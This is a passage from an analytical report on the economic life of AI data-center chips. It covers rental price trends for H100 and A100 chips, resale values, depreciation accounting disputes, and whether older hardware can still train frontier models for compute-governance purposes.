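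### How long the rent stays above the cost

Rents on old chips fall because customers can switch to new ones. When new chips do twice as much work per dollar as before, a customer will pay only about half as much for an hour on an old one. Suppose price-performance doubles every D years. A chip that rents for R dollars an hour when new will then rent for R × 2^(−t/D) after t years. The owner retires it when the rent has fallen to c, the cash operating cost per hour. Solving for t gives:

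economic life = D × log₂(R/c)

The logarithm is the number of times the rent can halve before it reaches the cost. If the rent starts at ten times the cost, it can halve about 3.3 times. With price-performance doubling every 2.5 years, Epoch AI's long-run estimate, the chip stays worth running for about eight years. If hardware progress slowed until doubling took five years, the chip would stay worth running for about 17.

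| Starting rent divided by cash operating cost | Doubling every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 years | 8.3 years | 16.6 years |
| 5 | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 11.6 years |
| 4 | 3.4 years | 5.0 years | 10.0 years |

A chip's economic life depends more on the pace of hardware progress than on the rent. Doubling D doubles the life, while doubling R only adds one D to it.

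The formula treats the operating cost as constant and assumes that customers care only about the cost of computation, but a chip with too little memory for the models people want to run will lose its customers sooner than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that customers can get as many new chips as they like. If new chips are sold out, customers can't switch, and old chips' rents no longer have to follow the price of new ones.

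*Depreciation* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog, cites an estimate that Bitcoin mining machines stayed economic for only 16 months, while their owners spread the cost over five years in their accounts. Newer machines used less power, and competition was fierce. If a machine's earnings halve every year, a 16-month life means it starts out earning only about 2.5 times its running cost. AI chips have a much wider margin over running cost. Zeoli puts the cash cost of an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, of which power is only $0.05 and data-center space $0.36. The lower power consumption of newer chips therefore gives owners little reason by itself to retire an A100.

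### When an old chip takes up a better chip's place

When an owner can't get more power or space, keeping an old chip also costs the profit a newer one could earn in its place. Let s be the hourly profit that the best available replacement would make there after covering its purchase price. The owner should retire the old chip when its rent falls to c + s, so its economic life becomes D × log₂(R/(c + s)). If R is ten times c and the doubling time is 2.5 years, that life is 8.3 years when s is zero, 5.8 years when s equals c, and 5 years when s is 1.5 times c.

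Prices from 2026 allow a rough test. One thousand watts can power two and a half A100s, at about 400 watts each, or one B200. Zeoli puts A100 rents in September at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, with a midpoint of $1.30. The data firm Silicon Data recorded B200 rents of $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a computing cluster from second-hand parts, put the price of a B200 at $75,000, including its share of the server. The table spreads that price over five years of continuous use and assumes that power and space cost the same for both options.

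| Per hour, for 1,000 watts | 2.5 A100s | One B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $3.25 | $5.50 |
| Power and space | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Purchase price | already spent | $1.71 |
| Left over | $2.25 | $2.79 |

On these numbers, the owner of a full data center should replace its A100s, although each one earns about three times what it costs to run. But this result is sensitive to the B200's rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the B200 at $3.68 in April. At that rent, the B200 would leave only $0.97 an hour, and the owner should keep the A100s. The break-even rent is just under $5, and the owner would have to collect it for five years while newer chips push rents down. Interest on the purchase price would further strengthen the case for keeping the A100s.

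Analysts disagree about whether owners are short of places to install chips. SemiAnalysis said the bottleneck was data-center capacity in 2025, chip production in early 2026, and financing by the middle of that year. Global Data Center Hub, a newsletter, wrote in its November 2026 article *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that power was still the bottleneck. If new chips are scarce, an owner has nothing better to put in the old chip's place, so s is close to zero and the old chip stays.

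### H100 rents from 2023 to 2025

Zeoli writes that an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, but he doesn't say who charged that price. The news site LeoDex dates an $8 rent to early 2024 in *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike*. SemiAnalysis's figures are more useful because they separate two kinds of price. Its composite index combines survey data with prices from large clouds, smaller providers and online marketplaces, and gives the large clouds the most weight. Its one-year contract range covers the middle half of the prices reported in a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers.

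| Period | H100, one-year contract | H100, composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |

On one-year contracts, the H100's rental price fell from about $2.98 to $1.70, or 43%, in the two years to October 2025. Contract prices are the better guide to what chips earn, because customers rent most capacity on terms of six months or longer. Measuring from the $8 price of 2023 gives a fall of almost 80%, but that compares a short-term price during a shortage with the middle of the contract range.

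The retirement formula predicts this decline closely. If rents halve every 2.5 years, a chip that rented for $2.98 in late 2023 would rent for $1.71 two years later. Some of that agreement is luck, since the survey ranges are wide, but until October 2025 H100 rents fell at roughly the long-run pace of price-performance improvement.

Buyers recovered their money despite the fall. Zeoli estimates that an H100 which cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, earned about $65,000 after cash costs in its first three years. He uses the composite index and assumes customers rent the chip 70% of the time. An owner who instead signed three one-year contracts at the survey's middle prices, and collected rent for every hour, would have earned about $48,000 and recovered the purchase price early in the third year. Neither figure accounts for interest or staff costs.

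### The rise in 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that contract rents reached $2.35 by March 2026. The survey's range for April was $2.10 to $2.70, while the formula predicts about $1.50. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier, although the formula predicts a drop of 43% to 56% over that time.

Two of the formula's assumptions had failed. Customers could not switch to newer chips, because providers had sold out of every type of chip they rent on demand and had already booked all capacity due before August or September. New computation also stopped getting cheaper. Memory prices rose steeply, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations. SemiAnalysis estimates that Blackwell chips now generate 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier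 models as Hopper chips did a year earlier, but that speed doesn't help customers who can't get Blackwell chips, and H100 contract rents rose 40% from their low.

The composite index hardly moved while contract rents rose by more than a third. Providers that rent by the hour seldom change their posted prices, so when demand rises they run out of chips before they raise prices. A customer may therefore be unable to find a chip at a posted price of $2.80. SemiAnalysis has a stake in this market because it sells rental data and helps arrange rentals.

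Later figures all show rents rising, but they differ on how much. Silicon Data put the H100 at just under $2 in January and nearly $3 in August, while Zeoli gives a spot price of $2.75 on 14 September. In late October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures from Ornn, another data provider, and two news outlets reported them differently. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a 35% rise for the H100 since January, and iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%. iXBT also reports that H100 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis's contract prices were climbing, and began their main rise in May.

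CoreWeave reported in November that rents for its Ampere and Hopper chips had risen 30% to 50% in one quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*. Its executives told analysts that they had raised all prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter*. Together, the two increases come to about 38%, which is within the reported range.

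Prices on long leases hint at how long owners expect high rents to last. In October 2026 a provider in eastern China asked 84,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on a five-year lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That is 14.58 yuan, or roughly $2, per chip per hour. A one-year lease elsewhere in China cost 87,000 yuan a month, only about 4% more. If both sides expected rents to halve every 2.5 years, the five-year lease should be nearly 40% cheaper than the one-year lease. But no customer had yet signed at the five-year price, so it shows only what the seller hoped to get.

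An H100 can have a long economic life even without a shortage. Zeoli puts the H100's cash cost at $0.40 an hour, the same as the A100's. That is probably too low, because an H100 can draw 700 watts. If the cost rises in proportion to power, it is about $0.70. If rents halve every 2.5 years from the late-2023 contract rate, an H100 would be worth running for about five years at the higher cost, until the end of 2028, and about seven at the lower cost, until the end of 2030.

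### The A100 after six years

Zeoli treats the A100 as a completed test of how fast rents fall. Amazon's cloud business began renting it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020. In September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a decline he puts at 18% a year. If rents had halved every 2.5 years, it would have rented for $0.78 by then.

The two prices may not be directly comparable, because $4.10 was one large cloud's public price and Zeoli names no provider or index for the later range. Large clouds tend to charge more than smaller providers, so part of the apparent fall may reflect a difference between sellers. If so, the A100 has held its value even better than an 18% annual fall suggests. The shortage raised the later prices, but perhaps not by much, since the A100's price rose only 9% in 2026, according to iXBT's account of Ornn's data. CoreWeave's claim of a 30% to 50% rise in one quarter is hard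 to reconcile with that, unless its customers pay on quite different terms.

At a cash cost of $0.40, even the low end of the current range leaves a good margin. If rents go back to halving every 2.5 years, an A100's rent will fall to its cash cost in early 2030 if it is $1.02 now, and in late 2031 if it is $1.58. CoreWeave's contract for A100s that runs into 2029 is therefore unsurprising, because an owner with enough space would expect to still be running the chips then.

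### How a chip can lose its resale value and keep working

Second-hand prices appear to have fallen much further than rents. Cao and colleagues found from eBay listings that a 16 GB V100, which cost $10,000 at its release in 2018, sold for about $60 by March 2026, a fall of 99.4%. A 40 GB A100 fell 84%, from $12,000 to $1,900.

These numbers are consistent with the rents, because a buyer pays only for the profits a chip has left. The chip in the first row of the retirement table rents for ten times its cash cost when new and has a life of 8.3 years. After six years its rent has fallen to about 1.9 times the cash cost, so the owner still makes money by running it. But its remaining profits are only about 4% of what a new one would earn over its whole life, so a buyer should pay very little for it, even though it has more than two years of profitable work left.

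A buyer of bare chips must also pay for servers, a network and space in a data center, and must find customers. The current owner has already done this. When Cao and colleagues priced a cluster of 128 used V100s in March 2026, the chips cost about $7,700 and the complete system about $22,000. At Zeoli's lowest rent, an A100 that customers use 70% of the time would earn about $3,800 a year after cash costs, twice the price of the used chip. Buyers would bid that price up if bare chips were easy to put to work.

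The second-hand prices are less reliable than they look. Cao and colleagues also list a used A100 at $5,800, three times the figure in their price history, perhaps because that one is the 80-gigabyte version. They fitted a curve to the prices and concluded that chips lose value faster as they age. The curve matches the few available points almost perfectly, but extending it to March 2028 gives an A100 price of about $10, less than a day's rent at current rates. That is very unlikely for a chip with paying customers into 2029.

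Newer chips have gained value in the shortage. The market-research firm TrendForce, citing Chinese press reports, describes an H200 system bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 that was worth 3 million, or 22% more, after more than a year of use. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports an H100 server on offer for 3.4 million yuan in September 2026. At the highest rent in the region, 85,000 yuan a month, a buyer would need 40 months to earn back the purchase price before costs. Shanghai Metals Market warns that one quote is not enough to establish a market price.

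### From training to lighter work

The usual account of a chip's working life has three stages. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) describes two years of training large models, two of answering users in real time, and two of batch work, such as processing a store of documents overnight. These stages are SiliconANGLE's own framework, not a measurement of what owners do, and SiliconANGLE discloses that many of the companies it writes about are its sponsors or clients.

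There are good technical reasons for such a pattern. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so slow chips delay the whole run, and a developer racing to release a model wants the fastest ones. A request to a finished model needs only a few chips, and an owner can serve more users by adding more chips. Batch work is even easier for older chips, because nobody is waiting for the answer. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports that the investment research firm Alpine Macro argued in late 2025 that a larger number of chips can often substitute for newer ones in inference.

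Cao and colleagues tested this with hardware well past SiliconANGLE's last stage. They bought V100s in 2024 for about $200 each and ran a 128-chip cluster for a year, serving language models to real users. A V100 has too little memory for a large model, and its links to other chips are slow. Ordinary software splits each layer of a model across several chips, which must exchange results constantly. The team instead gave each chip at least one whole layer. Each chip runs its layers and passes the result to the next chip, so little data moves between them. A model with 70 billion parameters took up to 80 such steps. The team also tested the used chips before installing them and kept 10% extra as spares.

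| Model size | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 29.2 | 2.15 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The figures are peak tokens per second per dollar of chip price, using second-hand prices for every chip except the B200. On the small model, the V100s produced 18 times as many tokens per second per dollar as the H100, but this fell to about 1.5 times on the large model, where the V100s matched the A100s.

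The table leaves out electricity, which determines whether chips this cheap are worth running. A V100 draws up to 300 watts, so at eight cents per kilowatt-hour it uses about $210 of power in a year of continuous work, more than three times its purchase price. With average grid electricity, second-hand systems can emit about four times as much carbon per token as current hardware on the small model and over 40 times as much on the large one. Cao and colleagues conclude that such clusters make sense only where power is cheap. The V100 is thus close to the end of its economic life in most places, about eight years after its release. However, versions with 32 gigabytes of memory now sell at a premium of around $200, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*.

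SemiAnalysis sees a different pattern in the current market. Many inference jobs, especially those using the largest models, run best on the newest systems, which closely link 72 chips, while training jobs can get their best value from H100s. Long agent tasks need far more memory and faster links than a short chat did when people first described the three stages, and some inference is now heavier than some training. Old chips still move to lighter work, which now means smaller models and jobs without a deadline.

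### What the owners say

The executives who know most about old chips also have a financial interest in what investors believe about them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* on 12 October 2026 that Meta will probably go on using chips after it has written them off, because even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. Feeley, a Substack writer who quotes the interview, notes that Zuckerberg was explaining why Meta owns its data centers. Meta has one of the largest fleets of Nvidia chips in the world, and its reported profits rise when it assumes that the chips last longer. SemiAnalysis's figures support his claim about the H100's value, but he was comparing it with October 2025, when contract rents were at their lowest. Feeley also points out that Zuckerberg's argument depends on compute staying scarce, and that Amazon shortened the life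 it assumes for some of its servers in 2025 because AI was developing so fast.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told his company's GTC conference in Berlin that continual software updates had extended the useful life of its chips from about four years to eight or more, according to *Nvidia: GPU могут служить более 8 лет*, another iXBT report. Nvidia sells more chips if buyers and lenders expect them to earn for longer. Software does make old chips faster, and Alpine Macro puts the gain for the A100 at two to three times since its launch. But rents depend on how an old chip compares with a new one, so software extends an old chip's economic life only if it speeds up that chip more than new ones or keeps it usable at all. Nvidia controls whether its old chips stay usable, and it dropped the V100 from new versions of CUDA after eight years.

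Google says its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are fully busy, and Amazon says it has never retired an A100 server, but neither remark shows how much the old chips earn. An owner can keep almost any working chip busy by charging little enough for it. Google also runs much of its own work on TPUs, and no outside customer sets a price for that. The remarks do suggest that both companies expect old chips to cover their cash cost, since otherwise they would save money by switching them off.

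CoreWeave's A100 contract is firmer evidence, because the customer has committed money until 2029, although Zeoli gives no price for it. The company has strong reasons to advertise rising rents, since it owes about $47 billion, lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026, and must persuade lenders that its older chips will keep earning. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, has the opposite interest. He points out that CoreWeave's annualised revenue per megawatt of power in use was $9.2 million, down from a year earlier. Rents can rise while that number falls, because customers on long contracts pay the old price until they renew. Bernstein analysts praised the quarter but warned that CoreWeave would be "among the first and hardest hit" when the shortage eases, according to CNA's *CoreWeave sparks AI cloud stock rally*.

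## What depreciation schedules show

Executives' remarks about old chips are hard to check, but their companies must also publish the accounting life of their servers in each annual report. It is usually five or six years. Some investors say this is far too long and that chips are actually finished in two or three. If they are right, the chips that a rule on new production doesn't cover would soon stop mattering, so it matters what the accounting life measures.

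### One chip, two methods

Straight-line depreciation charges the same amount every year. For a $40,000 chip, that is $10,000 a year over four years, $6,667 over six or $5,000 over eight. After three years, the chip's book value (the cost not yet charged) is $10,000, $20,000 or $25,000, respectively.

A front-loaded method charges more of a chip's cost in the early years. The textbook version is sum-of-years-digits. For a chip with a six-year life, the owner adds 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 to get 21, then charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on. Zeoli compares the two methods for an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network.

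| Year | Cash earned after running costs | Straight-line charge | Front-loaded charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | $11,429 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | $9,524 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | $7,619 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,714 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $3,810 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $1,905 |

The figures for the last three years assume that rents stay at $2.35 an hour. Half the cash arrives in the first two years, so an owner using straight-line depreciation reports a profit of $25,800 in the first year and $5,300 in the sixth. Zeoli says the front-loaded charges track the cash within a few percentage points throughout, and that nobody in the industry uses them. His numbers support front-loading mainly in the first year, when shortage prices bring in 32% of the cash. The front-loaded method charges 29% of the cost that year, and the straight-line method charges 17%. In the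 second, third and sixth years, the straight-line charges are closer to the cash.

The choice of method also matters more when a fleet is growing. If the number of chips grows 50% a year, 61% of them are no more than two years old, and straight-line depreciation equals 31% of the cash the fleet earns. If the fleet stops growing, that share rises to 40%, so owners' reported margins would fall by about nine points even if no chip earned less. A cap on chip production would also lower reported margins in this way, unless scarcity raised rents enough to offset the drop.

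### What the companies file

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change | Effect on the year's expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | six years, five for some equipment | some equipment cut from six years, January 2025 | up $1.4 billion (2025) |
| Meta | five to 5.5 years | most equipment raised to 5.5, January 2025 | down $2.92 billion (2025) |
| Alphabet | generally six years | none stated | |
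| Microsoft | two to six years | none stated | |
| CoreWeave | six years | raised from five, January 2023 | down $20 million (2023) |
| Lambda | five years | | |
| Nebius | four years | | |

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) took the first five rows from the latest annual reports, and Microsoft's covers the year that ended in June 2026. The Lambda and Nebius figures come from SiliconANGLE and date from November 2025. CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius all rent out AI chips, yet on a $40,000 chip Nebius would record $10,000 a year in depreciation and CoreWeave $6,667.

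Amazon extended the assumed useful life of its servers from three years to four in 2020, five in 2022 and six in 2024. The last two extensions cut its depreciation by $3.6 billion in 2022 and $3.2 billion in 2024, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. SiliconANGLE notes that the big cloud companies had all moved to six years before most of the AI spending began, so they were depreciating AI chips on a schedule they had worked out for ordinary servers. In July 2024, the accounting newsletter The Dig questioned whether companies could keep assuming six years as data centers filled with GPUs.

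Six months later Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment back to five years. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* give the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, as the reason. The filing doesn't identify the equipment, but the extra depreciation rose from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $392 million in the third and, by subtraction, about $510 million in the fourth. Amazon must have been buying a lot of this equipment during the year, which is consistent with most of it being AI servers.

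Meta lengthened its schedule on the same day. Its engineers could see the same chips coming, so the two schedules can't both be based only on how fast technology moves. Both may be reasonable, because Meta uses its machines for its own work, such as ranking advertisements, while Amazon has to find paying customers for its machines.

When a company changes an asset's accounting life, it doesn't revise past charges but spreads the remaining book value over the remaining years. If Amazon cut a $40,000 server's schedule from six years to five after two years of use, the remaining book value would be $26,667. Spreading that over three years instead of four would raise the yearly charge from $6,667 to $8,889. The charges would still add up to $40,000, which Amazon paid at the start.

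A US law of July 2025 again lets companies deduct the full price of qualifying equipment in its first year, according to edgar.tools' *Income Taxes*, which reproduces an Amazon filing. A company can therefore write off a chip immediately for tax purposes while depreciating it over six years in its reports to shareholders.

### Burry's $176 billion

In late 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called stretching depreciation schedules "one of the more common frauds of the modern era," according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. He puts the useful life of AI chips at two to three years and estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

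Burry's arithmetic is less open to doubt than his premise. Shortening the depreciation period from six years to three adds a sixth of the purchase price to the yearly charge for three years, then removes the charge for the next three. Zeoli puts capital spending by the four largest buyers at about $1.28 trillion from 2024 through 2026. If half of that went on chips and servers, a three-year life would add roughly $100 billion to expenses in 2026 alone. If Burry's premise is right, his total looks rather low.

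The premise is much harder to defend. H100s from 2023 are now about three years old and rent for several times their cash operating cost. An accusation of fraud also implies that managers know the schedules are wrong, but the companies publish the useful lives they assume and the dollar effect of each change. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have seen how long chips stay in use. Ma reports that Alpine Macro also replied, saying it expects demand from China, including its black market, to support the value of old chips. That reassures investors, but black-market sales would undermine export controls.

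Fortune (2026) reports a similar case from an analyst named Brightman, who says AI hardware loses its value in about three years. He counts a machine as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly depreciation and the cost of the capital tied up in it. This test is stricter than economic life because it counts the purchase price. It is also partly circular, because the result depends on the depreciation schedule it is supposed to judge. A $40,000 chip that brings in $12,000 a year after running costs easily covers the yearly charge of $6,667 on a six-year schedule, but not the $13,333 on a three-year schedule.

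### Kshirsagar's accounting subsidy

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at CITP, is more concerned with competition than with share prices. He argues that chips last one to three years but companies depreciate them over five or six, and that the difference works as a subsidy. His example is Microsoft, which spends about $80 billion a year on AI. If half of that buys hardware that lasts three years, the true cost of one year's purchases is about $13 billion a year, but Microsoft reports about half that. He thinks the lower reported cost helps Microsoft support OpenAI, which can then charge customers less while they are choosing a supplier. By the time the full cost appears in Microsoft's accounts, he argues, switching would be too much trouble for those customers.

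His example covers a single year's purchases. If Microsoft spent $40 billion on hardware every year, the gap in annual depreciation between the two schedules would peak at $20 billion in the third year and close by the sixth, when annual depreciation would be $40 billion under either schedule. The effect therefore peaks higher than he says, but it is temporary unless spending keeps growing, which it has.

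Kshirsagar's argument has two weaknesses. Part of his evidence for short chip lives is the unnamed Google architect's remark, which the records of actual chip failures contradict. A depreciation schedule also doesn't create cash. Microsoft has paid $40 billion whichever method it uses, and reporting a higher profit doesn't give it more money to spend on OpenAI. The subsidy can work only if investors and lenders take the reported profit at face value and supply capital more cheaply. Kshirsagar includes that channel and invites corrections, but professional investors read the same footnotes as Burry and can adjust for the schedule.

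Amazon's cloud business offers early evidence of how the charges affect profits. According to figures Hudson Labs collected, depreciation and amortization rose from 11% of its sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 19% two years later. Its operating margin was about 38% in both quarters, though it dipped to 33% in the second quarter of 2025. This is one company during a chip shortage, so it doesn't rule out lower margins when rents fall.

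### Rajgopal's separate questions

According to Rajgopal, much of this dispute mixes up three questions that need different evidence: whether companies depreciate chips too slowly, whether they spend enough to keep their place in the market, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. Evidence that an old chip still works doesn't answer any of them.

A depreciation schedule can be correct even when the return on the chip is low. Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $7,500 a year after running costs for six years. A six-year schedule matches the chip's life, and its owner reports a profit of $833 every year. But the return is only about 3.5% a year, less than investors could probably get elsewhere.

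Rajgopal also distinguishes four ways to value a chip. Zeoli's H100 illustrates how far apart they can be after three years.

| Measure | What it means | Value after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | the price paid, less depreciation so far | $20,000 on a six-year schedule |
| Value in use | what the chip will still earn for its owner | about $16,500 to $36,000 |
| Exit value | what a buyer would pay now | up to about $60,000, from one seller's asking price in China |
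| Replacement value | the cost of buying the same computing capability new | under $20,000 |

The value in use is the undiscounted cash the chip would earn over three more years if customers rented it 70% of the time. The top of the range assumes that rents stay at $2.35 an hour and running costs are $0.40 an hour. The bottom assumes that rents halve every 2.5 years and running costs are $0.70 an hour. The replacement value is based on the GB300's rated performance per dollar, which was more than twice the H100's at the end of 2025. The Chinese price includes the chip's share of the server and comes from a market where American export rules keep chips scarce.

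Book value falls within this range, so a six-year schedule doesn't look reckless for this H100. It would look worse for a chip bought at the peak of the 2026 shortage if the shortage then ended.

Rajgopal's fifth measure is maintenance spending, which is what a company must spend to hold its position, an idea Warren Buffett described in a 1986 letter to shareholders. Investors often use depreciation as a stand-in, but the two can differ widely. Even if its old chips never break, a frontier AI developer has to spend about 2.7 times as much on training runs each year as the year before to hold its position, and replacing worn-out machines is a small part of what it must spend.

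To find out how much an outsider could learn, Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public information and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it doesn't rent computing power to others and has disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it has. Meta's accounts alone would not have been enough, because they put $98 billion of "servers and network assets" on one line at the end of 2025, with no separate figure for AI chips, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. In a shorter version of the analysis for Forbes, Rajgopal calls for a table of the fleet that investors can audit.

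### How an accounting choice can change what owners do

A depreciation schedule can influence the people who decide what to do with a chip, but it does not affect how fast the chip runs or when it breaks.

**Write-downs.** Under American rules, a company must test its equipment when there are signs that the equipment has lost value. If the cash it expects from using and then selling a group of assets is less than their book value, it reduces the book value to what a buyer would pay and reports the difference as a loss. Zeoli's H100 would pass this test at today's rents, with expected cash of $30,000 or more against a book value of $20,000, but would fail in the gloomier case above, with only $16,500 before resale value. A write-down doesn't use cash or take chips out of service, but a large one could make investors less willing to pay for the next order.

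According to Zeoli, loans secured on GPUs usually run for three to five years and no longer than the customer's contract. He treats these terms as better evidence than depreciation schedules because lenders lose their own money if they are wrong. But the terms don't show that chips are worthless after five years, because a careful lender wants its money back well before the chip stops earning, and a shorter contract means a shorter loan.

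Depreciation schedules can affect when owners replace chips. An owner who scraps a $40,000 chip after four years must charge the remaining $13,333 against profit at once under a six-year schedule, but has nothing left to charge under a four-year schedule. With the longer schedule, a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may therefore keep an old chip even when a new one would earn more in the same space. The tax schedule encourages replacement, because deducting the whole price in the first year makes a new chip cheaper. At the American federal rate of 21%, that deduction saves $8,400 on a $40,000 chip.

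### From accounting life to policy

Owners write chips off within six years, but a chip with a book value of zero can keep running, and an owner that has finished with it can sell it. Chips that a new rule doesn't cover may therefore still be in use more than six years after the rule begins.

Even if Burry and Kshirsagar are right about chip lifespans, their arguments don't support production control either, because they are about whether chips will earn back their price. Kshirsagar notes that when American telecom firms went bankrupt after 2000, buyers got their fiber cheaply and could use it for decades. He thinks three-year-old AI chips would be of little use to a new competitor, because its rivals would have the latest hardware. That may be true in the market, but somebody who wants to train a model of a fixed size could still use old chips, and could buy them cheaply from a bankrupt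 company.

If large write-downs frightened investors, companies would probably buy fewer new chips. Old chips would then keep a larger share of the world's compute, and any off-switches or location checks in new chips would take longer to spread. Governments planning such features should not assume that chip production will keep growing at its present rate.

Amazon's cut from six years to five is also some evidence that useful lives are getting shorter, because it lowered the company's own profit by $1.0 billion in 2025. Managers have little reason to do that unless they or their auditors believe the shorter estimate. But the cut applied to only part of Amazon's equipment, and five years is still much longer than the two or three that Burry has in mind.

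The published schedules are almost useless for counting chips because they combine AI chips with ordinary servers and network equipment. The table Rajgopal wants for investors would also help regulators if it listed chips by generation and year of purchase. Kshirsagar would require AI projects that receive government support to disclose realistic lifespans and replacement plans. A government could attach the same condition to export licences or tax breaks.

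## Whether older or weaker chips can train frontier models

Old chips that remain profitable to run matter for control of frontier AI only if developers can still train the largest models on them. Developers might use old chips directly, or use more of them to make up for their slower speed. The evidence comes from the chips developers have chosen in the past and from China, where export controls have left developers with older and weaker hardware.

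### What the frontier-life study counted

In March 2025, Epoch AI measured the frontier lives of chips by matching its records of AI models with its records of chip designs. Excluding consumer graphics cards, it found 14 designs that had trained at least one frontier model, meaning one of the ten largest when published. It then excluded two designs that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might use them again, which left 12. It chose seven months because, for chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same chip were no longer than that.

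| Chip designs | Models counted | Designs | Median life | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and later | frontier | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 |
| Before the V100 | frontier | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 |
| V100 and later | all notable models | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3 to 6.5 |

The last row has a shorter median because it includes several little-used designs that developers soon dropped. It also includes the chip with the longest life, which was used to train a notable model published 6.5 years after the chip's release.

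Epoch AI counts 149 frontier models in one place, but elsewhere says it identified the chips behind 64 of 88. The smaller numbers fit the averages better. Designs from the V100 onward trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each and earlier designs 2.1, whereas 149 models spread over 14 designs would average more than ten. The unknown hardware behind nine models could change the results.

Excluding chips still in use also biases the median downward, because those chips may last the longest. If both excluded designs outlast the median, it will rise to at most 4.5 years. With only five recent designs, the 3.9-year median is the life of a single design.

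A more basic problem is that the study records only what developers chose. They moved frontier training off the A100 once they could get enough H100s, which shows that they preferred the H100 but not what they could have done with only A100s.

### Is the H100 still a frontier training chip?

The H100 came out in 2022, so it had passed the 3.9-year median by late 2026 and will pass 4.5 years by mid-2027. In December 2025, IFP found that developers had trained most of the recently published frontier models on Hopper chips. It knew of no published model trained on Blackwell but expected that to change during 2026.

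Outsiders can't reliably tell which of the largest models of 2026 were trained on H100s. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an analysis by Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, found no information about the hardware behind at least 40% of top models. It adds that Epoch AI reports training hardware for only 38% of closed models. Without disclosure, nobody can apply the seven-month rule to the H100 with much confidence.

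Colossus 1, xAI's supercomputer in Tennessee, held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s in mid-2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI still put it at 280,000 H100-equivalents, about the total for those chips, and listed Anthropic as its user. A frontier developer is therefore using a site made up mostly of older Hopper chips (H100s and H200s). This is only indirect evidence that such chips can train frontier models, because Anthropic may not be using the site for training.

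At the useful speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, the 200,000 Hopper chips in Colossus 1 could perform 10²⁷ operations in about two months. The largest training runs of 2026 probably require on the order of 10²⁷ operations, so H100s in large numbers can still perform enough operations for frontier training. But the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Colossus 1 now has about a quarter of the capacity of its successor, Colossus 2. An H100 owner who wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to keep building bigger clusters.

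IFP expects future chip designs to be used at the frontier for less time, because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three. That is plausible if each generation brings a large gain, but developers will have less reason to switch if the gains per dollar shrink.

### Replacing a Blackwell cluster with A100s

Suppose a developer wants to match the speed of a cluster of 100,000 B300s, which IFP treats as the flagship Blackwell chip. Nvidia's data-center chips usually come in servers of eight, and IFP gives the speed, maximum power and median rent of each type of server. The number of old servers the developer needs is the cluster's speed divided by the speed of one old server.

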